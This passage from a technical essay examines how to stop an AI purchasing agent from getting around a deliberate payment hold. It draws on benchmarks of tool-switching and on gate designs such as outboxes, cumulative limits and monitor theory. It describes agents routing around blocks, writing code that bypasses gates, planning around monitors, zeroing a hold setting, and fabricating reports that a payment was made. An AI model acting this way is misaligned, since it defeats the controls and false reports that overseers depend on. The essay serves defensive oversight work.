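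Within a model family, the more capable models generally switched to the substitute more often. GPT-5 chose it in 76% of cases, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The small, medium and large InternVL3.5 models chose it in 38%, 57% and 75% of cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably switch at least as readily when the substitute is in plain view.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models keep costs down. They took 106 tasks that five models had already solved, added alternative tools, and gave each tool a cost. Gemini 3 Pro got 91% of the plans right at an average cost of 12.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82.5% right at 15.4. A company that discourages card payments by making them expensive relies on its agent to notice the expense, and some models evidently do this better than others.

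Substitutes are harder to use when the agent has to find them. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks in an environment with 1,665 tools. The agents couldn't see the full list of tools and had to search it by describing what they needed. The shortest solution to each task took at least five tool calls. In some runs, the researchers replaced tools that a solution needed with faulty or misleading ones, always leaving at least one way to finish.

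With nothing blocked, GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks. It solved about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when the remaining route was the longest one. The other models tested also did much worse when only the longest route was left. In the discovery model's terms, long routes have a low $p$, so covering the short ones first gives some protection against agents like these.

Across the ten models, agents that searched more broadly succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But in failed runs without blocking, 78% of the calls that got an agent no closer to the answer came after it had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to pick the tool they had retrieved most recently. When agents were about to give a wrong answer, the researchers told them to keep exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points.

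In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) more directly separated whether agents could find a route from whether they could use it. They gave agents tools that returned plausible but wrong results, such as a negative price. In some runs, a program detected the problem and attached a notice listing tools that could help. The agents could use those tools with or without the notice. Across four models, the notice raised the share of tasks completed from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a later experiment, a notice without the list did no better than no notice, and restoring the list raised completion by 11 percentage points.

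Those agents had feasible routes that they weren't using, and a short list was enough to change that. A company that puts a hold on transfers should therefore check what its error messages recommend. A notice that suggests paying by card could cause a lot of switching even if the model hasn't improved.

Other tests find much less switching. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined what 12 models did immediately after a tool first failed. Every model's most common response was to call the same tool again, which happened in 44 to 76% of cases. That isn't always a mistake, because some of the faults cleared up on a second try, and the models that retried most weren't consistently better or worse at the tasks. The agents mainly had trouble working out what had gone wrong. On a sample of 200 tasks, telling them what the problem was after a failure raised accuracy by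 25.5 to 35.5 points, while giving them ten more rounds without that information raised it by 3.5 to 11.5 points.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested how faults affected two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model inside three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. They based the mix of faults on problems developers had reported in 1,774 public software projects, and most of the faults were permanent. The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. After a fault, agents in one framework called a different tool 68% of the time, compared with 33% in each of the other two.

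| Test | Called a different tool | Retried the same tool | Stopped calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute in view, Gemini 3 Pro (Sun and colleagues) | 96% (78% the intended substitute) | 1% | 0% |
| Substitute in view, GPT-4o (Sun and colleagues) | 89% (42% the intended substitute) | 6% | Under 1% |
| Notice listing useful tools (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | 82% (49% a listed substitute) | 14% | 4% |
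| MCP-Bench framework (Iannillo and colleagues) | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain framework (Iannillo and colleagues) | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK framework (Iannillo and colleagues) | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| Several kinds of fault, 12 models (Tian and colleagues) | Most of the rest | 44 to 76% | Under 12% |

The spread makes it hard to give a single switching rate for AI agents. The rate depends on whether the agent can see a substitute, the kind of fault and the framework. The figures also describe single actions, and an agent that retries twice before switching may still reach the outcome well within six hours.

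### Whether larger models recover better

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's scale does not make it more tolerant of faults. Their larger model has 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the smaller has 20 billion. Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score and completed 91% of its runs, compared with 96% for the smaller.

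This is weaker evidence against the discovery model than it sounds. The two models scored almost the same when nothing was broken, so the larger one was hardly more capable on these tasks. The estimate is also imprecise. The fraction of its normal score that the larger model kept could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 higher to 0.39 lower than the smaller model's. But the result does undermine using a model's size as a stand-in for its ability to find another route.

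*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested models with a failing search tool and a working backup, and the results fit this reading. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B kept using the failing tool, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to the backup. Three of these four models are about the same size, and the two that switched are from a newer generation.

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on ten sets of tasks, with and without tool failures. The failures lowered performance in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. On one set of retail tasks, Qwen3-235B kept 73% of its normal success rate and the much smaller Qwen3-4B kept 28%. But on a set of function-calling tasks, Qwen3-235B kept 44% and Qwen3-8B kept 56%. These figures combine failures that a retry could fix with ones that required a switch, so a switching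 rate can't be calculated from them.

Chen and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model to recover from tool failures by rewarding it for completing tasks while some of its tools were down. Its success rate on new retail tasks with failures rose from 20% to 26%. With added notes on which tools could replace others and how often past recoveries had worked, the rate reached 41%. Some of the training tasks had no working route left, and the right response was to stop and pass the problem to a person. The researchers did not reward this, partly because they worried that doing so would teach the model to give up too soon.

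Developers have good commercial reasons to train agents to work around failures, since customers don't want an agent that gives up whenever a website is down. This training may make agents better at finding substitute routes even if their general capability stays the same. It gives them a lot of practice at getting around blocked tools, but perhaps very little at recognizing when someone has blocked a tool on purpose.

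### A fault or a refusal

How an agent responds also depends on how it learns of the failure. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 models the same error text in different ways. They left it in the tool's reply or repeated it in a new message, with or without a sentence of guidance, and sometimes removed the failed call from the conversation. The models' next actions changed with the delivery, and no single form was best for every model. For example, removing the failed call made Llama models much worse at stopping or continuing when they should, and keeping it while adding a new message avoided the problem.

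If the agent couldn't fix an error, such as a refusal of access, the guidance was to stop trying and tell the user what had happened. In a small test, the added message made a coding agent better at reporting such refusals. This suggests that a company could raise $g$ by wording its hold carefully. An agent could mistake "Transfer delayed" for a fault. It would have much less to infer from a message saying that staff are reviewing the payment and that the review applies however the agent sends it. This would still depend on the agent's cooperation, so it can't replace a delay on the other routes.

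A permission error is the closest thing to a restriction in these benchmarks. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks, each designed with an alternative way to finish, and introduced nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. The agents still reached the right answer in 59% of runs when a file was missing, but in only 7% when the system denied them permission to read it. In 78% of the permission-denied runs, they gave no false answer and generally reported that the data was unavailable.

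This may reflect respect for the refusal, or the agents may have found the alternatives harder to use in those tasks. The final answers don't show whether an agent decided to stop or ran out of ideas. In the remaining 15% of permission errors, the agents made up an answer. An agent facing a hold might likewise tell staff that it has paid an invoice when it hasn't. Dividing responses into waiting, switching and giving up leaves out this possibility.

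A proper test of the optimistic reply would give agents the same blocked tool and the same substitute, and vary only whether the block was accidental or deliberate. If capable agents used the substitute when the block was accidental but waited when it was deliberate, that would be good evidence that they apply a restriction to the outcome and not just to the blocked tool. None of these benchmarks makes that comparison, so defenders have better evidence that capable agents can switch than that they will wait when a block is deliberate.

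### Using capable models to list routes

The company can use capable models too. Suppose that before it deploys the purchasing agent, it runs the same model $n$ times with instructions to list every way money could leave, and then covers each route that turns up. If every search finds each route independently with probability $p$, the chance that the deployed agent still finds an uncovered one is

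$$1-\left(1-p(1-p)^n\right)^k.$$

With 20 routes and $p=0.2$, the chance is 99% with no searches, 35% after ten and under 5% after twenty. A larger $p$ also helps the defender, because each search then finds more.

Repeated searches by one model aren't really independent. If the earlier searches miss refunds, the hundredth will probably miss them too. This does less harm when the deployed agent is the same model, since it is likely to miss the same routes. A stronger agent may find them, so the company should search with a model at least as capable as the one it deploys. Someone also has to check the suggested routes, because some won't exist and others will be too slow to matter.

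Ordinary programs can list some of the routes more reliably. In Liu and colleagues' retail tasks, every tool had a formal description of the information it needed and returned. A program could use these descriptions to find the sequences of calls that led from the facts in a request to the answer. This is how the researchers knew that a route remained after each block. A company with similar descriptions of its payment tools could map the routes automatically and calculate the fastest. The program would miss routes that go through a colleague, which language models are better suited to suggesting.

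Panthi and Abdelfattah automatically compiled lists of substitute tools from public information, so that an agent with a faulty tool would know what else to try. A company that delays one tool can use the same lists to see which others it needs to delay. It should repeat this check whenever it changes the model behind the agent, even if the tools stay the same.

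## Gating an AI agent's actions, sequences and external effects

The company can't count on the purchasing agent to wait when a hold blocks one route, so it needs gates that work without the agent's cooperation. It can check each action when the agent proposes it, either alone or together with the actions before it. It can also hold the results at the *effect boundary*, the point where the agent's work becomes lasting or visible outside its workspace.

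### Checking every access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every protected object. Here the protected object is the company's money, so checking the transfer tool isn't complete mediation if the agent can also pay by card without a check.

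Complete mediation is stricter than coverage because it also applies to slow routes, such as the three-day cheque, which coverage can ignore. But it is weaker in that a system can check every payment within a millisecond of the request, leaving staff no time to respond.

Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so designers have to show that they have anticipated every threat. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the gaps, because honest users rarely try unauthorised routes. A payment system could run for years without anyone noticing that an old test account can still send money. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommend keeping protective mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line, and refusing any access that isn't expressly permitted.

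They also point out that a user may be able to change the rules. To find out whether someone can open a file, you need to know who is on the list of permitted users, who can edit the list, and who can decide who edits it. If the purchasing agent can edit the setting for how long transfers are held, it can set the hold to zero and then pay.

### Gates on single actions

An *action-level gate* checks each proposed action separately. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. The developer labels each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent can do it without approval. The user has to approve every file upload, because uploading is labelled always irreversible. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so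 a language model assesses each click to determine whether it needs the user's approval.

A click can open a menu or place an order, so the type of action doesn't determine its effect. Complete mediation ensures that the gate checks every click, but the check can still be wrong. If the model misclassifies an order button as a menu, the order goes through without the user seeing it.

Some gates enforce a fixed rule and need no such judgement. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents handled customer-service requests for a simulated bank. An agent had to verify a customer's identity before changing any records, and the researchers called any change made before verification an unauthorised write.

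They first tried a program that tracked the phase of each conversation and sent the agent back if it entered the phase for carrying out requests without having verified the customer. This barely changed the rate of unauthorised writes, which occurred in 4.4% of tasks with the program and 4.3% without it. The program had to infer the phase, and when it inferred wrongly, the agent could change records without a check. The share of tasks completed correctly fell from 46% to 20%.

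They then moved the same rule to the tool call. Whenever an agent tried to change records before verifying the customer, the gate intercepted the call and returned an instruction to verify first. Over 96 runs, the agents made 467 writes, none of them unauthorised, and completed 49% of tasks correctly. The average cost of a task rose from about 0.9 cents to 2.2 cents, because verification made some conversations longer.

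This part of the experiment used one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the result of zero unauthorised writes probably doesn't depend much on the model, since ordinary code refused the calls. It depends more on the list of tools that the gate checks. Lim and colleagues counted eight tools as able to change records. If they had overlooked a ninth, the gate would probably have let its changes through, and their count of unauthorised writes would not have included them.

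Written instructions were less reliable than code. With instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 still made unauthorised writes in 15.6% of tasks, compared with 41.7% without them.

### Two tools with the same effect

Suppose the company's gate holds every call to a tool named "send transfer". It still lets "pay by card" through, even though both tools take money out of the company, because the rule checks the tool's name rather than its effect.

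The company can add a second rule for cards and a third for refunds, but these cover only the routes it has thought of. It would do better to label tools by what they can do and apply the rule to everything labelled "spends money", much as one rule in the bank experiment covered all the tools that could change records. The gate would block any unlabelled tool, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about permission. If the company forgets to label a new payment tool, the agent can't pay with it, which is inconvenient but safe.

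Labels work badly for general-purpose tools. A web browser can read a price list or place an order, and a tool that runs programs can do whatever the program does. If the company labels the browser "spends money", the agent has to wait a day to look up a price, but without that label it can buy things straight away. To tell these uses apart, the gate would have to inspect each page or program, which would require the same kind of judgement as the language model in Magentic-UI makes.

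### Gates that look at the whole path

Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the organisation. Both actions may be part of its job, but together they can leak confidential data. To catch this, the organisation needs a *path-level gate*, which checks a proposed action together with the actions before it.

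They describe each rule as a function:

$$\pi_j(A,P_i,s^*,\Sigma)\in[0,1].$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is the path it has taken so far, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes next. $\Sigma$ is what the organisation knows from all its agents, such as which have seen confidential data. The result is the probability that the action would break rule $j$. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

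For leaks, they suggest giving each piece of data a sensitivity level. If the proposed action sends something outside, the score is the highest level of any data the agent has read so far, divided by the highest possible level. Otherwise the score is zero. Suppose the company uses levels from 0 to 4 and blocks any action that scores above 0.5.

| What the agent has read | Proposed action | Score | Result |
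|---|---|---|---|
| Public price list (level 0) | Email to a supplier | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Customers' bank details (level 3) | Internal calculation | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Customers' bank details (level 3) | Email to a supplier | 0.75 | Blocked |

An action-level gate based only on the type of action would not distinguish between the two emails. The path-level gate needs only a running record of the highest level, so it doesn't have to reprocess everything the agent has done. But the record is crude, so if the agent reads bank details in the morning and emails a different supplier about paper clips in the afternoon, that email also scores 0.75.

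When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

$$v_i=1-\prod_j(1-\pi_j).$$

This has the same form as the formula for an agent's chance of finding a route, and it treats the rules as independent. Twenty rules that each give a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 64%, so the gate may block an action that every rule rates as low-risk. The combined score also means little unless the individual scores are accurate probabilities, and in the commercial system the paper describes, they are only ratings of how serious a concern is. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

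A path-level gate can also help with payments. The company might give a high score to a transfer made an hour after someone changed the supplier's bank details. This would catch a dangerous combination of steps that are each permitted, but someone still has to think of each combination and write a rule for it.

Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. If the gate blocks an email, for example, the agent might put the same figures in a shared document that the supplier can open. That action scores zero unless the company has classed sharing a document as sending data outside. An agent that can run code might also write its own function for sending email, and the message would bypass the gate.

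They also assume that agents don't plan around the gate, and call this assumption fragile. An agent that remembered its past scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each scored low. The company can add rules to block such paths, but it will usually discover them only after an agent has used them.

### Working in a copy

A gate at the effect boundary doesn't depend on a list of suspicious paths in the same way, because it can check what the paths produce before it takes effect. The idea comes from databases, which group changes into *transactions* so that either all of them take effect or none do. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does something similar for AI agents.

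Cordon opens a transaction when an agent starts a task and intercepts every tool call that could change something. If the agent edits or deletes a file, the change happens in a copy of the workspace, where only the agent can see it and build on it. If the agent tries to send a message or contact an outside service, Cordon puts the request, with its destination and contents, in an *outbox*.

Cordon also records how the agent uses information. Suppose an agent investigating a computer failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log, and drafts a message to colleagues based on the summary. Cordon links the log to the summary and the summary to the message. It can then treat the message as possibly containing the secret, even if the message no longer contains the key's exact text. It can also distinguish this message from one about something else, which the running record of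 sensitivity levels can't do.

When the work is ready, Cordon validates it as a whole, checking the changed files, the waiting messages, where their contents came from and what the agent had permission to do. If everything passes, Cordon *commits* the transaction by copying the changes into the real workspace and releasing the messages. Otherwise it *rolls back* the transaction, discarding the copy and cancelling the messages. An action that needs a person's approval stays in the outbox until they decide.

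Few systems for AI agents offer anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### How well Cordon works

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent would do something harmful, such as changing a sensitive file through a routine-looking command. With no protection, the harm occurred in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while defences adapted from existing types, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26.

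The comparison makes existing defences look weaker than they might be in practice. The 45 workflows pair each of nine types of defence with each of five kinds of risk, so each defence was tested alone on only five cases. A company that used several together might stop more than 14 of the 45. The rules that Cordon enforces also define what counted as a violation in the tests. Its perfect score is good evidence that it can apply its rules across several steps, but much weaker evidence that it would stop harms nobody has written a rule for.

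The costs depended on what happened when Cordon asked for approval.

| Response to approval requests | Average time per task | Calls to the model | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 162 | 0 |
| Approve all | 31.4 seconds | 119 | 45 |
| Approve some | 31.1 seconds | 127 | 40 |
| Reject all | 23.6 seconds | 125 | 36 |

Cordon reduced the number of calls to the model, partly because it ended some harmful tasks early, which wouldn't happen with harmless ones. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents with Cordon completed 90% and 100% correctly, compared with 87.5% and 100% without it, so it doesn't seem to interfere with normal work.

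The extra time comes from waiting for approval. Excluding that wait, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, so the wait must have averaged roughly 12 seconds when every request was approved. A company whose staff take six hours to respond should expect a much longer delay.

Cordon can protect only what passes through it and what it can observe. It can't observe all the effects of an unsupported plugin, for example, so it either blocks the plugin or records that something has happened outside its control. It also can't recall a message after releasing it.

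*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that delays fewer actions. If an agent is arranging a trip, Atomix lets it reserve a hotel immediately, because the reservation can be cancelled later. It holds the confirmation email, which can't be unsent, until the rest of the booking succeeds. In one test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that shouldn't have been sent and released all 500 that should have been.

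This result depends on correct labels, since Atomix would send an email at once if somebody had labelled emails reversible. The hotel can also see the reservation before the agent cancels it. If the aim is to keep a competitor from learning about a planned trip, cancelling the booking afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

### One delay for every route through the outbox

Cordon releases effects as soon as they have passed validation and received any approval they need, so validation alone gives staff no time to respond. The outbox is a good place to add a delay because, like a release step that all payments share, it is a cut for every route that passes through it. If the company alerts staff when an effect enters the outbox and holds it there for six hours, staff have enough time to respond to transfers, card payments and refunds.

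If a more capable model finds a new sequence of steps that ends in a card payment, the payment still waits in the outbox. To use an outbox, the company has to know every channel through which the agent can affect anything outside the company's systems. There are usually fewer of these channels than routes leading to them, which the company would have to anticipate if it relied on rules about actions or paths.

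An outbox can even delay the agent's email asking someone in accounts to pay an invoice, because that email is also an external effect.

Holding every email slows the agent's work. If settling a refund takes three messages to a supplier and each is held for six hours, the holds alone take 18 hours. If the company releases ordinary emails at once, the agent can reach the accounts department immediately. The company could instead put the hold on the final release step that all its payments share. This would also catch payments made by accounts staff, though their honest payments would have to wait too.

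| Route | Rule on the transfer tool | Outbox that holds everything | Outbox that releases emails at once | Hold on the shared release step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Card payment | Not held | Held | Held | Held |
| Supplier refund | Not held | Held | Held | Held |
| Email asking accounts to pay | Not held | Held | Not held | Payment held |
| Agent's own program contacting the bank | Not held | Not held | Not held | Held only if the bank accepts no other requests |

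A payment or its circumstances can also change during a long hold. Staff may approve a $500 payment at noon, and by six o'clock the amount or the account number may be different. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose tying each approval to the exact final action, checking that it is still valid just before the action happens, and letting the agent use it only once. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval, and exactly one succeeded.

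Wu and colleagues don't claim that their design ensures complete mediation. Whether every path to an effect crosses the boundary depends on how an organisation sets up its systems.

### What the outbox misses

An agent that can run programs may be able to contact the bank without using the company's payment tool. Cordon partly prevents this by blocking network access for commands unless a tool declares that it needs access. The company should also keep bank passwords and card numbers out of the agent's workspace, so a program that reaches the bank can't log in.

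*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that anyone with independent access to a supplier can bypass a gate like this. If a second agent has its own login at the bank, the purchasing agent could ask it to make the payment. An outbox that holds only messages leaving the company wouldn't stop that request. To cover this route, the company has to put both agents behind the same outbox or hold payments at the bank.

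Holding an agent's outgoing effects also comes too late to keep information from the agent itself. If the company doesn't want the agent to see customers' bank details, it has to gate what the agent reads, for example by removing unnecessary fields from a document before the agent receives it. It can't undo the disclosure once the agent has read the information or a supplier has received it.

Borrowing a general classification of actions is risky. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) puts reading a file or querying a database in the safest class, because these actions change nothing in the world and need no undoing. That suits its purpose of letting users change their instructions partway through a task. But a company worried about confidentiality needs to treat some reads as irreversible.

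An outbox can also let an invoice be paid twice. If the agent queues a transfer, doesn't see the money leave, and queues a card payment for the same invoice, both go out after their six-hour wait. Systems often prevent duplicates by giving each request a key and refusing to carry out a second request with the same key, but this doesn't help if the agent uses a new key for the second payment.

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a supplier carries out a request but its reply gets lost. A program that then tried another supplier duplicated the effect every time. The tests used scripted requests and no AI agent, so they don't measure how often a real agent would do this. A clearly worded hold should make duplicates less likely, and staff should be able to see all the payments for one invoice together.

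### Small effects that add up

To save time, the company might hold only payments over $1,000. The agent could then send 40 payments of $900 in an afternoon, moving $36,000 without a hold. A path-level gate would also miss this if it scored each payment separately and found each one harmless.

The remedy is a *cumulative limit*, which applies to the total over a period of time. If payment $j$ has amount $x_j$ and leaves at time $t_j$, the company can require at every time $t$ that

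$$\sum_{t-W<t_j\le t}x_j\le L.$$

Here $W$ is the length of the period and $L$ is the limit. With a limit of $5,000 in any six hours, the agent can send five payments of $900. A sixth would bring the total to $5,400, so the company holds it for review.

The payment limit should apply to a rolling period. With a limit of $5,000 per calendar day, the agent could send $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. The period should also be at least as long as staff take to respond. If they take six hours, a limit of $5,000 in any one hour would let the agent send $30,000 before they responded to the first payment. A six-hour period would limit the loss in that time to $5,000.

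This lets the company leave small payments undelayed without giving up coverage, provided it redefines the outcome to be prevented as losing more than $5,000 in unauthorised payments before staff can respond, rather than losing any money at all. If nobody responds, an agent could still send $5,000 every six hours, or $20,000 a day. A second limit over a week or a month would help contain that loss.

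A spending limit has to apply to the total across every route and every agent. With separate limits of $5,000 on transfers, cards and refunds, an agent can send $15,000. If ten agents each have their own limits, the company can lose ten times as much. In Kaptein and colleagues' function, the shared information $\Sigma$ could hold the common total.

Agents that act at the same moment can still exceed a shared limit. If two agents both see that the company has spent $4,500 and each sends $400, the total reaches $5,300, which is over the limit. The company can prevent this by making each agent reserve its amount before paying, so that the second agent sees a total of $4,900 and has to wait. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial system they describe may miss violations when many agents act at once, because its shared record takes time to update.

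They also propose a limit on the total risk from all of an organisation's agents, but the total includes only the score of each task's last step. An agent could send a risky email halfway through a task and finish by filing a note, and under the leak rule the task would add nothing to the total. Adding up the scores of all the steps that send something outside would be closer to what the organisation cares about.

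Cordon includes a cumulative limit on deletions. In one of the 45 workflows, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it had permission to use, which a sandbox could have allowed. Cordon rolled back the task because the command would delete more files than the threshold allowed. But each new task starts a new transaction. If the threshold were 100 files, an agent could delete 90 in each of ten tasks, so the company would also need a total that carried over between tasks.

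Some totals are harder to define than a sum of money. An agent might put one confidential price in each of 50 emails, and the harm would depend on what a reader could work out from all 50 together. The company can count the confidential records the agent sends out, but the count is only a rough guide to the harm.

### The cost of holding everything

Holding every action may guard against wrong labels and small effects that add up, but it delays every step of a task. If a company holds each step of a 20-step task for six hours, the holds add five days, compared with six hours for a single hold at the outbox.

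Holding every action also gives reviewers too much to do. Suppose the company's agents take 1,000 actions a day. Of these, 850 only read or search, and 110 are changes the company can undo exactly. Another 25 are changes it can partly make up for, such as a booking it can cancel for a fee. The last 15 are irreversible. The company has one reviewer, who works seven hours a day. A careful review takes three minutes and catches 90% of harmful actions, while a quick glance catches 30%. An action goes ahead when its hold ends unless someone has stopped it.

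| What the company holds | Actions held per day | Reviewer time per action | Total time needed | Harmful irreversible actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with careful review | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 50 hours | 13% |
| Everything, with a quick glance | 1,000 | 25 seconds | 7 hours | 30% |
| Irreversible actions and those with only partial remedies | 40 | 3 minutes | 2 hours | 90% |
| Irreversible actions only | 15 | 3 minutes | 45 minutes | 90% |

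In the first row, the reviewer has time for only 140 of the 1,000 actions, so 86% go ahead without review. The company would need about seven reviewers to check every action, and they would spend most of their time looking at searches. Mozannar and colleagues make the related point that when several agents run at once, the main limit is people's ability to oversee them.

The advantage of holding fewer actions depends on the labels. If a share $q$ of the harmful irreversible actions are mislabeled and go straight through, the reviewer stops $0.9(1-q)$ of them. That is better than glancing at every action as long as $q$ is below two thirds. A company with reasonably good labels should therefore hold only some actions, even if it expects to miss a few harmful ones.

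To estimate its reviewers' workload, the company needs to know how often agents take each kind of action. Zhai and colleagues measure a task's reversibility by the share of its available tools whose effects need no undoing or can be exactly undone. This share is easy to calculate in advance, but it could mislead the company because an agent with ten tools, two of them irreversible, might use those two for 1% of its actions or for 90%.

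Holding only irreversible actions leaves the reviewer with 6 hours 15 minutes a day, enough to check 125 of the 985 actions that went straight through. These checks can reveal wrong labels, though they come too late to stop the actions. If 10 of the 985 were mislabeled, a random sample of 125 would include at least one on about three days in four.

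## Judging actions by their predicted outcomes

An outbox can hold a payment because money leaves the company through channels the company controls. Suppose the company plans to buy a large amount of copper and wants to hide this from sellers, who would raise their prices. Its purchasing agent sends out forty ordinary price enquiries in a week. A few traders discuss the enquiries and guess that a big order is coming, and the price rises by 4%. No single message caused the rise, and people outside the company took the last step, so the outbox had no final release to hold.

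A secret that spreads or an opinion that changes raises the same difficulty. To stop such an outcome, the company needs an *outcome-level gate*, which the outcome itself triggers, whatever route leads to it. Sometimes the gate can wait until the outcome has begun, as with the American exchanges' market-wide trading halts, where the exchanges can see the first part of a fall and stop the rest. This can't work for a secret, because once a competitor knows it there is nothing left to stop, so the gate has to act on a prediction.

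### What a predictive gate needs

The company has to define the outcome so that somebody could later check whether it happened, as with "Our suppliers' copper quotes rise by more than 3%." If the outcome were "Our bargaining position suffers", nobody could tell whether a gate had predicted it accurately.

The gate also needs a model of consequences, which estimates how likely the outcome is if the action goes ahead. Copper may get dearer anyway, so the useful figure is how much the action adds to the risk:

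$$\Delta(a)=\Pr(O_H\mid h,a)-\Pr(O_H\mid h,\varnothing).$$

Here $O_H$ means that the outcome happens within a time horizon $H$, $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $a$ is the proposed action, and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The gate holds the action if $\Delta(a)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Each of the forty enquiries may fall below the threshold, so the gate has to keep a running total, as it does for small payments.

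The prediction horizon must cover the time from the last step the company controls to the outcome. For a bank transfer, that is a few minutes. If traders take five days to react to an enquiry, a gate that uses a one-day horizon will never hold an enquiry. But a longer horizon makes the prediction harder, because other people make more decisions before the outcome.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

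*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a forbidden step. The monitor has access only to the steps so far and the one about to happen, not to later steps or to what the program would have done in other circumstances.

Such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules with no repairable violations. If a run breaks such a rule, some finite beginning of the run already breaks it, and nothing afterwards can undo the breach. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file, but it still has to recognise every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

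"The supplier eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because the payment may still come however long the supplier has waited. "The agent's messages don't reveal the copper order" is not one either, because checking it requires comparing the messages with what the agent would have sent with no order planned, and a monitor can't make that comparison from a single run. For example, forty enquiries reveal nothing if the agent sends forty every week.

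The company can still enforce a stricter rule in its place, such as a limit of five copper enquiries a week, though this will also stop some harmless messages. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks actually enforce a substitute like this.

The result also does not rule out predictive gates. "No action goes ahead if its predicted risk is above $\tau$" is a safety property, because any violation can be detected as soon as the action starts, and a monitor can enforce it perfectly. But the guarantee applies to the predicted risk, and it extends to the actual outcome only as far as the prediction is accurate.

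Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish the steps a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can block logins for three minutes after a failed attempt by watching the clock and refusing them, but it can't guarantee that a delivery will follow a request within three minutes, because it can neither stop the clock nor make the delivery happen.

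An imposed delay is like the rule about logins. A monitor can ensure that no payment leaves within six hours of its alert, but it can't ensure anyone reviews the payment in that time. The company can only observe a rise in the copper price, so any enforceable rule has to apply to an earlier step.

Schneider's monitor can only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor which can also suppress actions and insert its own can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. An outbox has this extra power when it holds a payment and releases it once approval arrives, but it still can't control steps that happen outside the company.

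### Checking a program before it runs

The company might prefer to inspect the agent's code beforehand and approve it only if it will never cause the outcome. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), point out that deciding whether any possible program will ever take a prohibited action is equivalent to solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether any possible program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

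No checker can always determine whether a program will make a payment. Suppose we add an instruction to pay a supplier at the end of a program that makes no payments. The new program pays exactly when the original finishes, so a checker that could always predict payments could also always determine whether a program would finish, which is impossible.

Several things remain possible:

- A monitor can wait until the prohibited action is about to happen and stop it then.
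- A checker can answer questions about a limited number of steps. To find out whether a program finishes within 100 steps, it can try every input the program could read in that time. With two possible symbols per step, that is up to $2^{100}$ inputs, or more than $10^{30}$, so a question can be decidable and still hopeless in practice.
- A checker can approve only what it can prove harmless and reject everything else, including some harmless programs. Restricting the purchasing agent to a dozen fixed functions makes such proofs much easier.
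- The company can change the program so that it no longer needs an answer.

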